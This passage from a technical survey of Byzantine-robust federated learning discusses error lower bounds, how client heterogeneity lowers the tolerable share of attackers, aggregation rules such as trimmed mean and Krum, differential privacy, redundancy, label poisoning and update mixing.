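The server has to compromise between 0 and 1 only because it must return a single model. If exactly two clients are Byzantine, the best model must be 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0.5 is right if only one of the two unusual clients is honest. A server that could return all three as a list would be sure to include the best one. Allowing for fewer attackers adds only three more candidates, including 0.8 for the case with none. Returning a list removes the unavoidable error, but the server still cannot identify the attackers, and somebody has to choose from the list. Training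 separate models for different clients also removes the single-model requirement.

This argument assumes that the server has no outside information about the clients. If it does, it may be able to tell the two worlds apart. Charikar and colleagues proposed semi-verified learning, in which the server also has a few data points verified as genuine. As a rule of thumb, choosing from a list of m candidates takes on the order of log m verified points.

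However, the verified data must include the unusual cases. Suppose every client holds the same amount of data and the server draws ten verified examples at random from the honest clients' data. In World 1, clients 1 and 2 hold a quarter of that data, so the chance that the sample includes none of theirs is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. If the unusual clients held only 1% of the honest data, the chance would be about 90%, and the sample would usually give the server no reason to believe them.

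The accuracy of the list also matters, because the server uses its trusted data to choose an answer from it. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that a server can use far fewer trusted points than the model has parameters, but that earlier algorithms produced only rough lists and therefore rough answers. The best accuracy semi-verified learning can achieve was still an open question in 2025.

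Karimireddy and colleagues point to earlier methods that overcame heterogeneity by giving the server the entire training set. This is possible when a company distributes its own data to rented or volunteered computers, but it defeats the purpose of federated learning. Without the training set, the server would need evidence that the clients' data are genuine. Proof that each client had computed its gradients correctly would not be enough, because the attackers in World 2 do compute them correctly.

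**Attackers may do anything.** El-Mhamdi and colleagues even let attackers know the dataset, but the two-world argument needs almost none of this power. To attack, clients 1 and 2 only have to agree on an invented dataset and train on it, so preventing them from learning about the other clients does not help the server.

Restricting what attackers can send would help. If faulty clients could send only random noise, two clients that kept pointing towards 4 throughout training would almost certainly be honest, and the lower bound would no longer apply. But the resulting guarantee would cover only noise. It would not cover label flipping, which an attacker can carry out by controlling a client's data without controlling its software.

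Aiming for the median of the honest clients' preferred models, instead of their average, can remove the conflict between the worlds. The median is 0 in both, so the server can return 0 and be right either way. But if clients 1 and 2 are honest, this leaves them with a loss of 8, compared with 4.5 at θ = 1. Using the median also doesn't always remove the conflict, because a single attacker can shift the median from one side to the other when honest clients are almost evenly split.

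A more modest goal is to return some weighted average of the honest clients' vectors, with possibly unequal weights. El-Mhamdi and colleagues discuss this goal as part of approximate agreement, an older problem in distributed computing. Returning 0 meets it in both worlds, because some honest client favours 0 in each. But the goal becomes impractical for models with many parameters. The method they cite for networks with unpredictable delays needs more than f(d + 2) participants to tolerate f attackers in a model with d parameters, so tolerating one attacker in a model with a million parameters would require more than a million participants.

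## Does heterogeneity lower the share of attackers that can be tolerated?

Heterogeneity can lower the tolerable share of attackers to well below one half. The unavoidable error of order (f/n) · G² rests on the assumption that the variance between honest gradients never exceeds a constant G². Under that assumption, a server can guarantee a finite error whenever attackers are a minority, but many ordinary learning problems violate the assumption. If the variance may also grow with the squared norm of the average honest gradient, at a rate B², no algorithm can guarantee a finite error once the share of attackers reaches 1/(2 + B²).

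### Why a constant bound fails

In the least-squares example of Allouah and colleagues, two honest clients each fit a line through the origin, with slope θ, to a single point. One client holds the point x = 1, y = 0, so its gradient is θ. The other holds x = 0, y = 1, which every such line misses by the same amount, so its gradient is 0. No constant G² can bound the variance of these gradients for all θ, but B² = 1 is enough even with G² = 0.

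Both clients have the same best model, θ = 0, but they differ in curvature, which is how strongly a client's gradient responds when the model changes. The B² term lets the condition hold because the average gradient grows along with the difference between the two clients' gradients.

The same repair works for a large class of problems. Suppose each client's loss is convex with curvature of at most L_max, and the honest average loss is strongly convex with constant μ. Allouah and colleagues proved that the heterogeneity condition then holds with

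B² = 2L_max/μ − 1

and with G² equal to twice the average squared norm of the honest gradients at the optimum. In the two-client example, L_max is 1 and μ is 1/2, so the formula gives B² = 3. That is a valid value but three times as large as necessary.

*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) shows that B² = 2Δ²/μ² suffices if the curvatures of any two honest clients differ by at most Δ in every direction. B² can therefore be zero for clients whose best models differ but whose curvatures are identical. Clients that sample their data from the same source have nearly identical curvatures, because Δ shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples each client holds.

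### The lower breakdown point

Allouah and colleagues' theorem covers honest clients that satisfy the condition with some G² above zero and whose average loss is strongly convex with constant μ. An algorithm can guarantee a finite excess loss for all such clients only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

and the excess loss it guarantees is then at least

f · G² / (8μ(n − (2 + B²)f))

With B² = 0, this gives the familiar breakdown point of 1/2 and the error limit from the ten-client example. Raising B² to 2 lowers the breakdown point to 1/4. At a Byzantine share of 0.2, it also raises the factor f/(n − (2 + B²)f) that multiplies G² from 0.2/(1 − 0.4) = 1/3 to 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1, so the minimum error triples. The table gives this factor for other cases.

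| Byzantine share | B² = 0 | B² = 1 | B² = 2 | B² = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.063 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.17 | no guarantee |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 | no guarantee |
| 24% | 0.46 | 0.86 | 6 | no guarantee |
| 30% | 0.75 | 3 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

When attackers are rare, a moderate B² hardly matters. Near the breakdown point, a few more attackers can multiply the error.

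The same clients can be described by different pairs of G² and B², and a larger B² usually allows a smaller G². The breakdown point limits the guarantees that can be derived from a particular pair. If the clients also satisfy a constant bound, with B² = 0 and a larger G², a guarantee still holds for attacker shares up to one half, but the error may be too large to be useful.

### How unequal curvature moves the optimum

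The proof again uses two worlds in which the server receives the same messages, but the clients now differ in curvature as well as in their preferred models. Take ten clients, at most two of them Byzantine, with G² = 3 and B² = 3. The Byzantine share, 0.2, is exactly the breakdown point. The clients' losses are as follows, where c is a small positive number:

- Clients 1 and 2 have the loss 2(θ − z)², with curvature 4 and a minimum at z.
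- Clients 3 to 8 have the loss cθ²/2, which is nearly flat, with a minimum at 0.
- Clients 9 and 10 have the loss 2θ², with curvature 4 and a minimum at 0.

In World 1, clients 1 to 8 are honest. The six flat clients have little influence on the average loss, so the best model is z/(1 + 0.75c), just short of z. In World 2, clients 3 to 10 are honest and the best model is 0. The server cannot distinguish the two worlds, so its safest choice is the midpoint of the two best models.

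The error is large only if z is far from 0, and a small c allows this without breaking the limit on heterogeneity. At World 1's best model, the flat clients' gradients are only c times the distance from 0, and the gradients of clients 1 and 2 are small too, because all the honest gradients must cancel. The honest gradients therefore differ little there. Farther from that model, their variance grows to about three times the squared average gradient, which B² = 3 permits. Setting z = 1/√c satisfies the condition in both worlds for every c in the table.

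| Curvature c of the flat clients | z | Best model in World 1 | Unavoidable excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.93 | 12.4 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 99.99 | about 1,250 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | almost 1,000 | about 125,000 |

When all ten clients had the same curvature, G² = 3 forced an excess loss of only 0.125. Here the excess loss has no upper limit, even though G² and the number of attackers are the same.

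Below the breakdown point, the condition stops c from shrinking to zero. For B² = 2, Allouah and colleagues' construction gives the flat clients a curvature of 1/3 and the four steep clients a curvature of 3, and z is about 2.31. The two best models are then 0 and 1.73, and the excess loss is at least 0.375, three times the limit for equal curvature.

### What robust gradient descent can guarantee

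An upper bound shows how much of this damage a real algorithm can avoid. Allouah and colleagues analysed gradient descent in which honest clients send full gradients and the server combines them with a rule of robustness coefficient κ. Suppose the curvature of the honest average loss never exceeds L, and the learning rate is 1/L. Each round then lowers the honest average loss by at least

(‖∇L_H(θ)‖² − squared error of the server's aggregate) / (2L)

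Since that squared error is at most κ(G² + B²‖∇L_H(θ)‖²), training makes progress as long as (1 − κB²)‖∇L_H(θ)‖² exceeds κG². After many rounds, the average squared gradient norm falls to at most

κG² / (1 − κB²)

For a μ-strongly convex loss, the excess loss falls to at most this amount divided by 2μ. These guarantees require κB² < 1. Otherwise, the server's error can be as large as the gradient it is estimating, and the aggregate may not give a descent direction.

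The factor 1 − κB² also slows training. In the strongly convex case, the part of the error that training can remove is multiplied by about e^(−(μ/L)(1 − κB²)) each round. With ten clients, two attackers, B² = 2 and the smallest possible κ, which is 1/3, 1 − κB² equals 1/3, so the server needs about three times as many rounds as with B² = 0. In 2023, Allouah and colleagues left open whether every robust algorithm must have this slowdown.

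Methods that speed up gradient descent may tolerate fewer attackers. Gaucher and colleagues studied an accelerated method whose number of rounds grows with the square root of L/μ instead of with L/μ. Their guarantee requires κB² to be below the order of 1/√(L/μ), whereas plain gradient descent only needs it to be below 1. In the worst case, where B² is as large as L/μ, the tolerable share is of the order of 1/(L/μ) for plain descent and 1/(L/μ)^1.5 for the accelerated method. If L/μ is 100, these shares are one client in a hundred and one in a thousand, ignoring constants. In their experiments too, plain descent was slower but more robust.

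### Does any rule reach the limit?

No rule has a κ below f/(n − 2f). If a rule had exactly this value, κ/(1 − κB²) would equal f/(n − (2 + B²)f), the factor in the lower bound. The condition κB² < 1 would become f/n < 1/(2 + B²), so the upper and lower error bounds would have the same breakdown point and differ only by a factor of 4.

In 2023, Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule with this κ. Nearest-neighbour mixing brought the κ of several rules to within a constant factor of it, which gives an error of the right order but not the right breakdown point. For example, if κ is four times the limit, the guarantee requires f/n < 1/(2 + 4B²). When B² = 2, this bound is 1/10 instead of 1/4.

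In 2026, Gaucher and colleagues proposed a form of centred clipping related to an estimator that Peter Huber introduced in 1964. In each pass, the server sets the clipping radius to the distance of the 2f-th farthest update, so it does not need to know how much honest updates vary. They proved that κ is at most 2f/(n − 3f) after enough passes, and described this as the smallest coefficient known. For B² = 2, this bound gives a guarantee up to a Byzantine share of 1/7.

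Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (*Byzantine Machine Learning*, 2026) showed that some published values of κ considered tight were too high. They also found that κ is at least 4f/(n − 2f) for Multi-Krum that averages n − f updates, when n > 3f. For Krum with an even number of clients, κ is at least (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2). This bound is close to 1 even with a single attacker among many clients, so Krum fails the condition κB² < 1 at any Byzantine share when B² = 2.

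A direct calculation shows that the coordinate-wise trimmed mean attains the limit. Gaucher and colleagues list a coefficient more than six times the limit, but theirs is only an upper bound. For each parameter, the server drops the f largest and f smallest values and averages the remaining n − 2f. Byzantine values can move an honest value by at most f places in the sorted order, so the result lies between the average of the n − 2f lowest honest values and the average of the n − 2f highest. The average of any n − 2f of the n − f honest values differs from the full honest average by at most √(f/(n − 2f)) standard deviations. Squaring this and summing over all parameters gives κ = f/(n − 2f), which equals the limit.

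Gradient descent with this trimmed mean thus has a guarantee at every Byzantine share below 1/(2 + B²), and no algorithm can extend that range. The guarantee is for the worst case, so another rule may be more accurate against a particular attack.

### Where training fails in practice

Allouah and colleagues tested the breakdown point by training a logistic-regression model on a tenth of MNIST. Each of 10 honest clients held images of a single digit, and between one and nine Byzantine clients flipped the signs of their gradients. The server mixed each update with its nearest neighbours, then applied the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median. All four methods failed to converge once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine.

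This is well short of one half, and the researchers present their theorem as the first formal justification for such early failures. But the experiment matches the theorem only loosely. Three attackers make up 23% of the clients and four make up 29%, so the experiment does not show the exact threshold, and nobody independently measured that B² was about 2. Gradients in logistic regression also stay bounded for any model, so some constant G² holds there and the theorem does not rule out a guarantee above a quarter. The failure of four related methods under one attack does not show that every method would fail, and a stronger attack might have defeated these four with fewer attackers.

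Gaucher and colleagues found that training failed at smaller Byzantine shares when the data was split more unevenly. They trained logistic regression on Dirichlet splits of MNIST and tuned the strength of several attacks to do the most damage.

Even extreme heterogeneity does not always lower the threshold to a quarter. In another test by Allouah and colleagues, three of the ten clients (30%) were Byzantine, and the seven honest clients each held one data point from a small regression dataset. Gradient descent with mixing and the trimmed mean still converged under sign flipping, Fall of Empires, ALIE and the mimic attack, although the attacks slowed it down. Earlier theory could not explain this result because it relied on a constant G², which fails for problems such as least-squares regression.

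### How tight are the bounds?

Nobody can compute G² and B² exactly for a realistic model, because the condition must hold for every possible θ. Allouah and colleagues estimated them for MNIST by checking the condition only along a line between two models. One was the optimum, which they found by training without attackers, and the other was a distant model in which every parameter was 10,000. At 101 evenly spaced points on the line, they measured the variance of the honest gradients and the squared norm of their average. For each of 100 candidate values of B², they calculated the smallest G² that satisfied the condition at all 101 points. They then chose the pair that gave the lowest error bound.

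The resulting bound was far smaller than the bound based on a constant G² alone, which was too large to be useful in practice. But the estimates are optimistic, because a line covers very little of a space with hundreds of dimensions and the true constants may be larger. The researchers also considered only values of B² up to (n − 2f)/f, where f/n equals the breakdown point, so the procedure cannot detect that a group of clients is past its breakdown point.

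In least-squares regression, the curvatures can be computed exactly, so the upper bound can be compared more directly with the measured error. With 20 honest clients holding one data point each, the two rose in much the same way as the number of attackers grew. But once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine, the bound exceeded the loss of the untrained model, so it no longer guaranteed any benefit from training. Allouah and colleagues attribute this to loose constants in the proof. They also estimated κ from the largest ratio they observed under four attacks, and an unseen attack could produce a larger one.

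The general formula for B² can be even more pessimistic. If L_max/μ is 100, it gives B² = 199 and a breakdown point of 1/201, or about 0.5%. Training may still succeed with 1% of clients Byzantine, because the true B² may be far smaller. In practice, the theory predicts how the tolerable share changes with heterogeneity more reliably than it predicts the share itself.

### When the server must also protect privacy

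A shared model can leak information about the clients that trained it. User-level differential privacy limits this leak by requiring that replacing one honest client's entire dataset change the probability of any published outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy, and servers usually achieve them by adding random noise.

Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, proved a lower bound for algorithms that must provide this privacy and withstand Byzantine clients. For any such algorithm, there are clients for which the expected squared norm of the honest average gradient is at least of the order

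(f/n) · G² + (1 + f/n) · d · G² · log(1/δ) / (ε²(n − f)²)

where d is the number of model parameters. The first term is the cost of Byzantine clients without privacy. The other is the cost of privacy, which rises with the size of the model and falls with the square of the number of honest clients. The extra f/n in its multiplier represents the interaction between the two problems. Since f/n is below one half, the interaction raises the privacy cost by at most 50%, so in order of magnitude the two costs simply add up.

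Whether the Byzantine term or the privacy term is larger depends on the number of clients. With 1,000 clients, 200 of them Byzantine, a model with 10,000 parameters, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the Byzantine term is 0.2 G² and the privacy term is about 0.86 G², ignoring the unknown constants. With 10,000 clients and the same Byzantine share, the privacy term drops to about 0.009 G², while the Byzantine term stays at 0.2 G². More data per client does not reduce either term in the worst case, because a client's examples may all be identical.

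This bound holds for any Byzantine share below one half and does not include B². A private algorithm is still subject to the 1/(2 + B²) limit because it applies to every algorithm. Xiang and colleagues also designed an algorithm whose remaining error is of the same order as their bound when losses are strongly convex. It uses running averages on both the clients and the server and relies on a trusted server to add the noise.

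If clients do not trust the server, they must add noise to their own updates before sending them, and the error from this noise shrinks more slowly as clients join. Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, compare earlier guarantees for this setting, which protect single records instead of whole clients. In the guarantee for one method, Safe-DSHB, the privacy term is inversely proportional to the number of honest clients, not to its square. This guarantee also assumes that gradients never exceed a fixed size, which is false even for simple quadratic losses. Islamov and colleagues' own method does not need this assumption.

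## When can the error floor be avoided?

Training can reach the honest clients' best model despite attackers if one model suits every honest client, or if leaving out any f honest clients would not change the best model. The first condition is enough only if honest gradients also stay similar during training. Restricting what attackers can do, or knowing what honest updates look like, can lower the error but does not remove it.

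### A model large enough to fit every client

Suppose one client holds the data point x = 1, y = 1 and another holds x = 2, y = 0. No line through the origin passes through both points, so the clients prefer different slopes. Adding an intercept allows the line y = 2 − x, which fits both points exactly, so both clients' gradients are zero there. Over-parameterised models, which have more parameters than they need to fit their training data, can fit many clients' data exactly in the same way. If one model fits every honest client's data perfectly, G² can be zero, and so can the error floor.

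Karimireddy and colleagues proved that robust training then reaches a point where the honest average gradient is zero. A robust rule's error depends on the variance of the honest updates, which in this case is at most B² times the squared norm of their average. As training nears the optimum, the honest updates become more alike, so attackers have less variation to hide behind. The rule must also allow less deviation as this happens. Centred clipping with a fixed radius τ does not, because each attacker can still shift the result by up to τ/n in every round.

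The theorem requires

B² < 1/(60cδ)

where δ is the Byzantine share and c measures the quality of the aggregation rule. With c = 1 and 10% of clients Byzantine, B² must be below 1/6. For a model with one parameter and an average gradient of 1, the honest gradients' standard deviation would have to stay below about 0.41.

Clients with very different data can exceed this limit. If nine honest clients send gradients of equal length at right angles to one another, the variance is eight times the squared norm of the average. Karimireddy and colleagues found that B² fell as they widened a network trained on MNIST, but it may still be far above 1/6. The general formula of Allouah and colleagues for convex losses, B² = 2L_max/μ − 1, cannot show that the condition holds, because it never gives a value below 1, even for clients with identical data, whose true B² is zero. It is therefore unclear whether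 real training meets the condition.

The condition is probably much stricter than necessary. If honest clients send full gradients, Allouah and colleagues' guarantee has no error floor when G² = 0 and κB² < 1. The table compares the two conditions, using c = 1 for the first and the smallest possible κ for the second.

| Byzantine share | Limit on B² from Karimireddy and colleagues | Limit on B² with full gradients |
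|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.67 | 98 |
| 10% | 0.167 | 8 |
| 20% | 0.083 | 3 |

The first theorem also covers sampling noise, but much of the gap comes from the constant 60 in its proof.

No model, however large, can perfectly fit both of two hospitals that give the same scan different labels, or both of two phone users who finish the same phrase with different words. The theorem also concerns the loss on the clients' training data, and a model that memorises those data may still do badly on new cases.

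### Can larger batches reduce B²?

Part of B² can come from small samples instead of lasting differences between clients. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, followed this part through training. In their linear model, each honest client has its own true parameters and draws τ fresh examples in every round. Up to a constant factor, the variance between honest gradients in round t is at most

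Γ + ω²Δ_t + N/τ

Here Γ is the mean squared distance between two honest clients' true parameters, and Δ_t is the mean squared distance from the current model to those parameters. The coefficient ω² shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/τ, and N depends on the label noise and the number of parameters.

Suppose two honest clients have true slopes of −1 and 1, so Γ = 2. If training starts at a slope of 10, Δ_t starts at 101 and falls to 1 when the model reaches a slope of 0. With ω² = 0.01, the middle term falls from about 1 to 0.01. Honest clients disagree most at the start, and with large batches their disagreement later settles near Γ.

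The middle term plays the role of B². Large enough batches keep its effect small enough that the guarantee no longer needs a separate limit on κB². The guarantee then holds for Byzantine shares up to one half, provided the aggregation rule has κ of order f/n. An error of order κΓ remains, because more examples do not change the clients' true parameters.

This result assumes that all clients' inputs have the same covariance, scaled to the identity matrix. The clients' losses then have the same curvature, and B² would be zero with unlimited data. In the earlier least-squares example, one client's input is always 1 and the other's is always 0, so larger batches would not help. Rescaling each client's inputs separately would equalise the covariances, but the same parameters would then represent a different model for each client.

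Toso and colleagues extend the analysis to nonlinear models, but their result requires large batches, whose size grows in proportion to the number of parameters times κ + 1/(n − f). For a million parameters, 100 clients, 10 attackers and the smallest possible κ, each client needs about 136,000 examples per round, ignoring constant factors. The examples must also be new in every round. Real clients usually reuse a fixed dataset, a case the researchers leave to future work.

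### Clients that can replace one another

In 2020, Gupta and Vaidya identified the exact condition under which a server can always recover the honest clients' best model, which they called 2f-redundancy. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) defines it as the requirement that, for any group of n − f clients, the total loss of every subgroup of at least n − 2f clients has the same minimisers as the total loss of the whole group. Removing up to f clients from such a group therefore doesn't change its best model.

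Suppose five clients, one of them Byzantine, help a server locate the point (a, b) = (2, 5) by measuring a, b, a + b, a − b and a + 2b respectively. If the second client falsely reports b = 9, the server can look for a point that agrees with at least four reports. Only (2, 5) does, because any other point would have to agree with at least three honest reports, and any two honest reports determine the point.

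Now suppose three clients measure a and two measure b. If one of the last two reports 5 and the other reports 9, the server cannot tell which is right. The model (2, 5) is still best for every honest client, so G² = 0, but only one of them measures b. With squared-error losses, B² is 3, so the breakdown point is 1/(2 + 3), which equals the fraction of clients that are Byzantine here. A shared best model is therefore not enough if too few honest clients have data on part of it.

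Liu, Gupta and Vaidya prove that redundancy is necessary by using attackers that pull in the opposite direction from the unusual honest clients. In the ten-client example, clients 1 and 2 favour 4, clients 3 to 8 favour 0, and clients 9 and 10 now favour −4. If clients 1 to 8 are honest, the best model is 1, and if clients 3 to 10 are honest, it is −1. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so its answer is off by at least 1 in one of them. Attackers can do this whenever removing f honest clients would change the best model.

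This arrangement also raises the earlier lower bound on the error. The variance of the honest gradients is still 3 in both cases, but the excess loss is at least 0.5 in one of them, compared with 0.125 when the attackers imitated ordinary clients. With equal curvatures, the same calculation gives a lower bound of f · G²/(2μ(n − 2f)) for any n and f. When B² = 0, this equals the upper bound for gradient descent with the trimmed mean, so no algorithm can have a better worst-case guarantee.

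**Why redundancy is sufficient.** Suppose every client sends its entire loss function. For each group of n − f clients, the server finds the best model and measures how far it moves when any f members are removed. The server picks the group whose best model moves least. If redundancy holds, the honest group's best model does not move, so neither does the chosen group's. The two groups share at least n − 2f honest clients, and the best model for those clients is also the best model for each group, so both groups have the same best model.

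Real data rarely satisfy 2f-redundancy exactly, so Liu, Gupta and Vaidya also define (2f, ε)-redundancy, which lets the minimisers move by up to ε. They prove that a deterministic algorithm can guarantee an answer within ε of the honest optimum only if this condition holds. When it does, the group search guarantees an answer within 2ε, because the chosen group's best model is within ε of the optimum for the honest clients in that group, which is within ε of the full honest group's optimum.

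The search requires far too much computation for large federations. With ten clients and two attackers, there are 45 groups with 28 subgroups each. With 100 clients and 20 attackers, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups. The researchers also analysed a faster method that discards the f longest gradients in each round and adds up the rest. Its error is proportional to ε, but its guarantee requires f/n < 1/(1 + 2L/μ), where L now limits the curvature of each honest client's loss. If L/μ is 10, the guarantee holds only when fewer than 5% of clients are attackers.

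Researchers disagree about how often redundancy occurs. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) describes it as arising naturally in many applications, including distributed learning. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya consider exact recovery extremely difficult, if not impossible, in practical distributed learning, because clients rarely share one data distribution. Their view seems to fit federated learning better. The server can avoid the error only if removing any f honest clients would leave the best model unchanged. This redundancy condition fails when a small group of hospitals has patient data that changes the best model.

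### Attackers that can change only their labels

An email provider may control the software that trains its spam filter while some users deliberately mark spam as legitimate. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers like these users, who can change any of their labels but otherwise follow the training procedure.

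This restriction makes the plain average usable. Let A be the greatest distance from the honest average gradient to a poisoned client's full gradient, and let ξ be the greatest distance from it to an honest client's full gradient. If a share δ of clients is poisoned, the plain average is off by at most δA, apart from sampling noise. A robust rule's error depends on ξ, because the rule may discard or shorten unusual honest updates. The average therefore does better when honest clients differ so much that A is at most the same order of magnitude as ξ.

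The table shows the resulting error floors as squared gradient norms in units of ξ², with constant factors omitted. The FABA rule repeatedly removes the update farthest from the current average.

| Aggregation rule | Error floor | 10% poisoned | 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | δ² | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| FABA | δ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.020 | 9 |
| Centred clipping | δ | 0.10 | 0.30 |

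The average does not eliminate the floor. Peng and colleagues proved that any algorithm that cannot identify the poisoned clients has a worst-case error of at least the order of δ² min(A², ξ²). The factor δ² does not contradict the earlier limit of (f/n) · G², because ξ² can be much larger than G². This is possible because ξ describes the most unusual honest client, while G² bounds an average over all of them.

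The experiments testing this prediction used ten clients, one of which either changed each digit label b to 9 − b or replaced it with the label to which the current model gave the lowest probability. On MNIST data divided evenly at random, a linear classifier was clearly less accurate with plain averaging than with robust rules. On a Dirichlet split with parameter 1, FABA and LFighter (a defence designed for label flipping) did best. When each client held a single class, averaging was the most accurate method for that classifier and for small neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The measured A and ξ were also close in this setting, as the theory requires.

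Even then, averaging performed worse than training without an attack. Some of that gap may come from the experiment's design, because the poisoned client held the only images of its class. The advantage appeared only in the most extreme split, so the results do not support using plain averaging on moderately uneven data.

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved in 2024 that certain robust rules are optimal against data poisoning, but Peng and colleagues explain that this earlier work allows poisoned clients to disturb training without limit. If attackers can change only labels, A stays finite. For a linear classifier with non-negative inputs, such as pixel values, A is at most 2√K times the length of the longest average input vector held by any client, where K is the number of classes. An attacker that can also multiply its pixel values by a million can make A enormous, and plain averaging then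 no longer protects training. The server can rely on averaging only if it can verify that clients run the correct software on inputs within a normal range.

### Updates with a known structure

Under label skew, the server may know that honest updates lie in a low-dimensional region, however far apart they are. Suppose cats look alike across clients, and so do dogs, but the clients hold them in different proportions. A client's full gradient is then the average of a cat gradient and a dog gradient, weighted by its share of each. If these are (2, 0) and (0, 2), a client with 70% cats sends (1.4, 0.6), and every honest update lies on the line segment between the two points. With ten classes, the segment becomes a shape with ten corners and at most nine dimensions, even if the model has millions of parameters.

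BOBA, a method that Bao, Wu and He proposed in 2024, uses this structure and a little trusted data. If a client holds only a rare class, its update lies at a corner of the shape, perhaps far from all the others, but is still legitimate. A sign-flipped update such as (−1.4, −0.6) lies outside the shape, so the server can reject it.

The structure does not expose an attacker that invents data, because a client with no dogs can still send (0, 2). *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related screening method against an attack that stayed within the permitted region. The attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.4% to 65.6%.

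They also tested BOBA when honest updates no longer fit its model. To help poorly served clients, each honest client multiplied its update by its current loss. A client with a loss of 3 would send (4.2, 1.8), which is off the segment, instead of (1.4, 0.6). Each round had ten honest clients and four attackers. Under inner-product manipulation, BOBA's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 11.2% on MNIST and from 83.8% to 27.7% on AGNews, a set of news articles on four topics. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 10.9% under the same attack and 81.6% when attackers sent random noise.

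The broken structure may not explain the whole collapse. In a separate MNIST test, Sun and colleagues changed their own method only by requiring the class weights to add up to one, as BOBA does. This lowered accuracy by between 1.0 and 2.4 percentage points under three attacks. The experiments also provide little evidence about how BOBA performs under ordinary label skew, the setting its designers built it for.

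Other departures from these assumptions are common in practice. If clients take several training steps before replying, their updates may not be weighted averages of fixed class gradients, because the model changes between steps. Hospitals may also use different scanners, so the same disease looks different at each site. An update from an honest hospital with an unusual scanner can then fall outside the permitted region, and the server may again mistake the hospital for an attacker.

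## Does mixing clients' updates before aggregation help?

Mixing often makes robust rules much more accurate when clients hold different data, but it cannot remove the error floor, and one form of it gives attackers more influence. The server averages each update with some of the others, chosen at random or by similarity, then applies a rule such as Krum or the median to the results. Averages differ less from one another than single updates do, so the rule is less likely to treat honest variation as an attack.

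### Averaging in random groups

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, which has four steps in each round.

1. The server shuffles the n updates.
2. It cuts the shuffled list into groups of s. The last group is smaller if s does not divide n.
3. It averages the updates in each group.
4. It applies a robust rule to the group averages.

In the earlier example, six of the eleven honest clients send +1 and five send −1, so the true average is 0.09. Without bucketing, the median is always 1. With s = 2, the server forms five pairs and leaves one client on its own. A pair with opposite values averages to 0. The median of the six group averages, taken as the midpoint of the two middle values, is 0 in about 87% of rounds and 0.5 in the rest.

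Averaging s independent values divides their variance by s, and Karimireddy and colleagues proved that bucketing does the same, in expectation, for groups that contain no attacker. But one attacker contaminates its whole group. If 5 of 25 clients are Byzantine and s = 2, up to 5 of the 13 groups are contaminated, which raises the Byzantine share from 20% to as much as 38%. A random shuffle produces this worst case, with the five attackers in five different groups, about 63% of the time. With s = 3 there would be only nine groups, and five contaminated ones would form a majority.

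The researchers therefore set the group size s to δ_max/δ, rounded down, where δ is the Byzantine share the server expects and δ_max is the largest share the underlying rule tolerates. For the median, δ_max is just under 1/2, so a Byzantine share of 20% allows groups of two. For Krum, their proof needs δ_max below 1/4, so the same share allows only groups of one, which means no mixing. If there are no attackers, the server can put everyone in one group and recover the plain average.

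An earlier version of the method, called resampling, made s copies of every update and distributed the copies at random among n groups of s. An attacker could contaminate s of the n groups, about the same share as in bucketing. The two versions converged at almost the same speed in tests with the geometric median. The researchers adopted bucketing because it gives the aggregation rule fewer vectors to process.

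### What groups of two achieve

Karimireddy and colleagues repeated their two MNIST experiments with s = 2. In one, no client was Byzantine but some digits were far rarer than others. In the other, all digits were equally common and 5 of 25 clients ran the mimic attack, in which attackers copy one honest client. The table shows test accuracy when clients hold different digits.

| Rule | No attacker, rule alone | No attacker, with bucketing | Mimic, rule alone | Mimic, with bucketing |
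|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Without an attacker, the gains are larger than they look. The four most common digits make up about 94% of the test images, so the model trained with the median, which reaches 95.6%, must have learned something about at least five digits. A model that recognizes only four could still reach Krum's 93.3%.

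Under the mimic attack, Krum gains about 16 points, more than any other rule, but it still ends lowest, at 53%. It returns a single group average, which reflects the data of only two of the 25 clients. With a fifth of the clients Byzantine, groups of two are also larger than the theorem allows for Krum.

Bucketing spreads Krum's selections more evenly across clients. In a test with 20 clients, two of which flipped their labels, Krum alone selected an attacker's update in almost every round. With bucketing at s = 2 or s = 3, its selections were spread more widely over the clients.

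### Averaging with the nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM), which Allouah and colleagues introduced in *Fixing by Mixing*, replaces the shuffle with a comparison of the updates.

1. The server computes the distance between every pair of updates.
2. It replaces each update by the average of its n − f closest updates, itself included.
3. It applies a robust rule to the n resulting averages.

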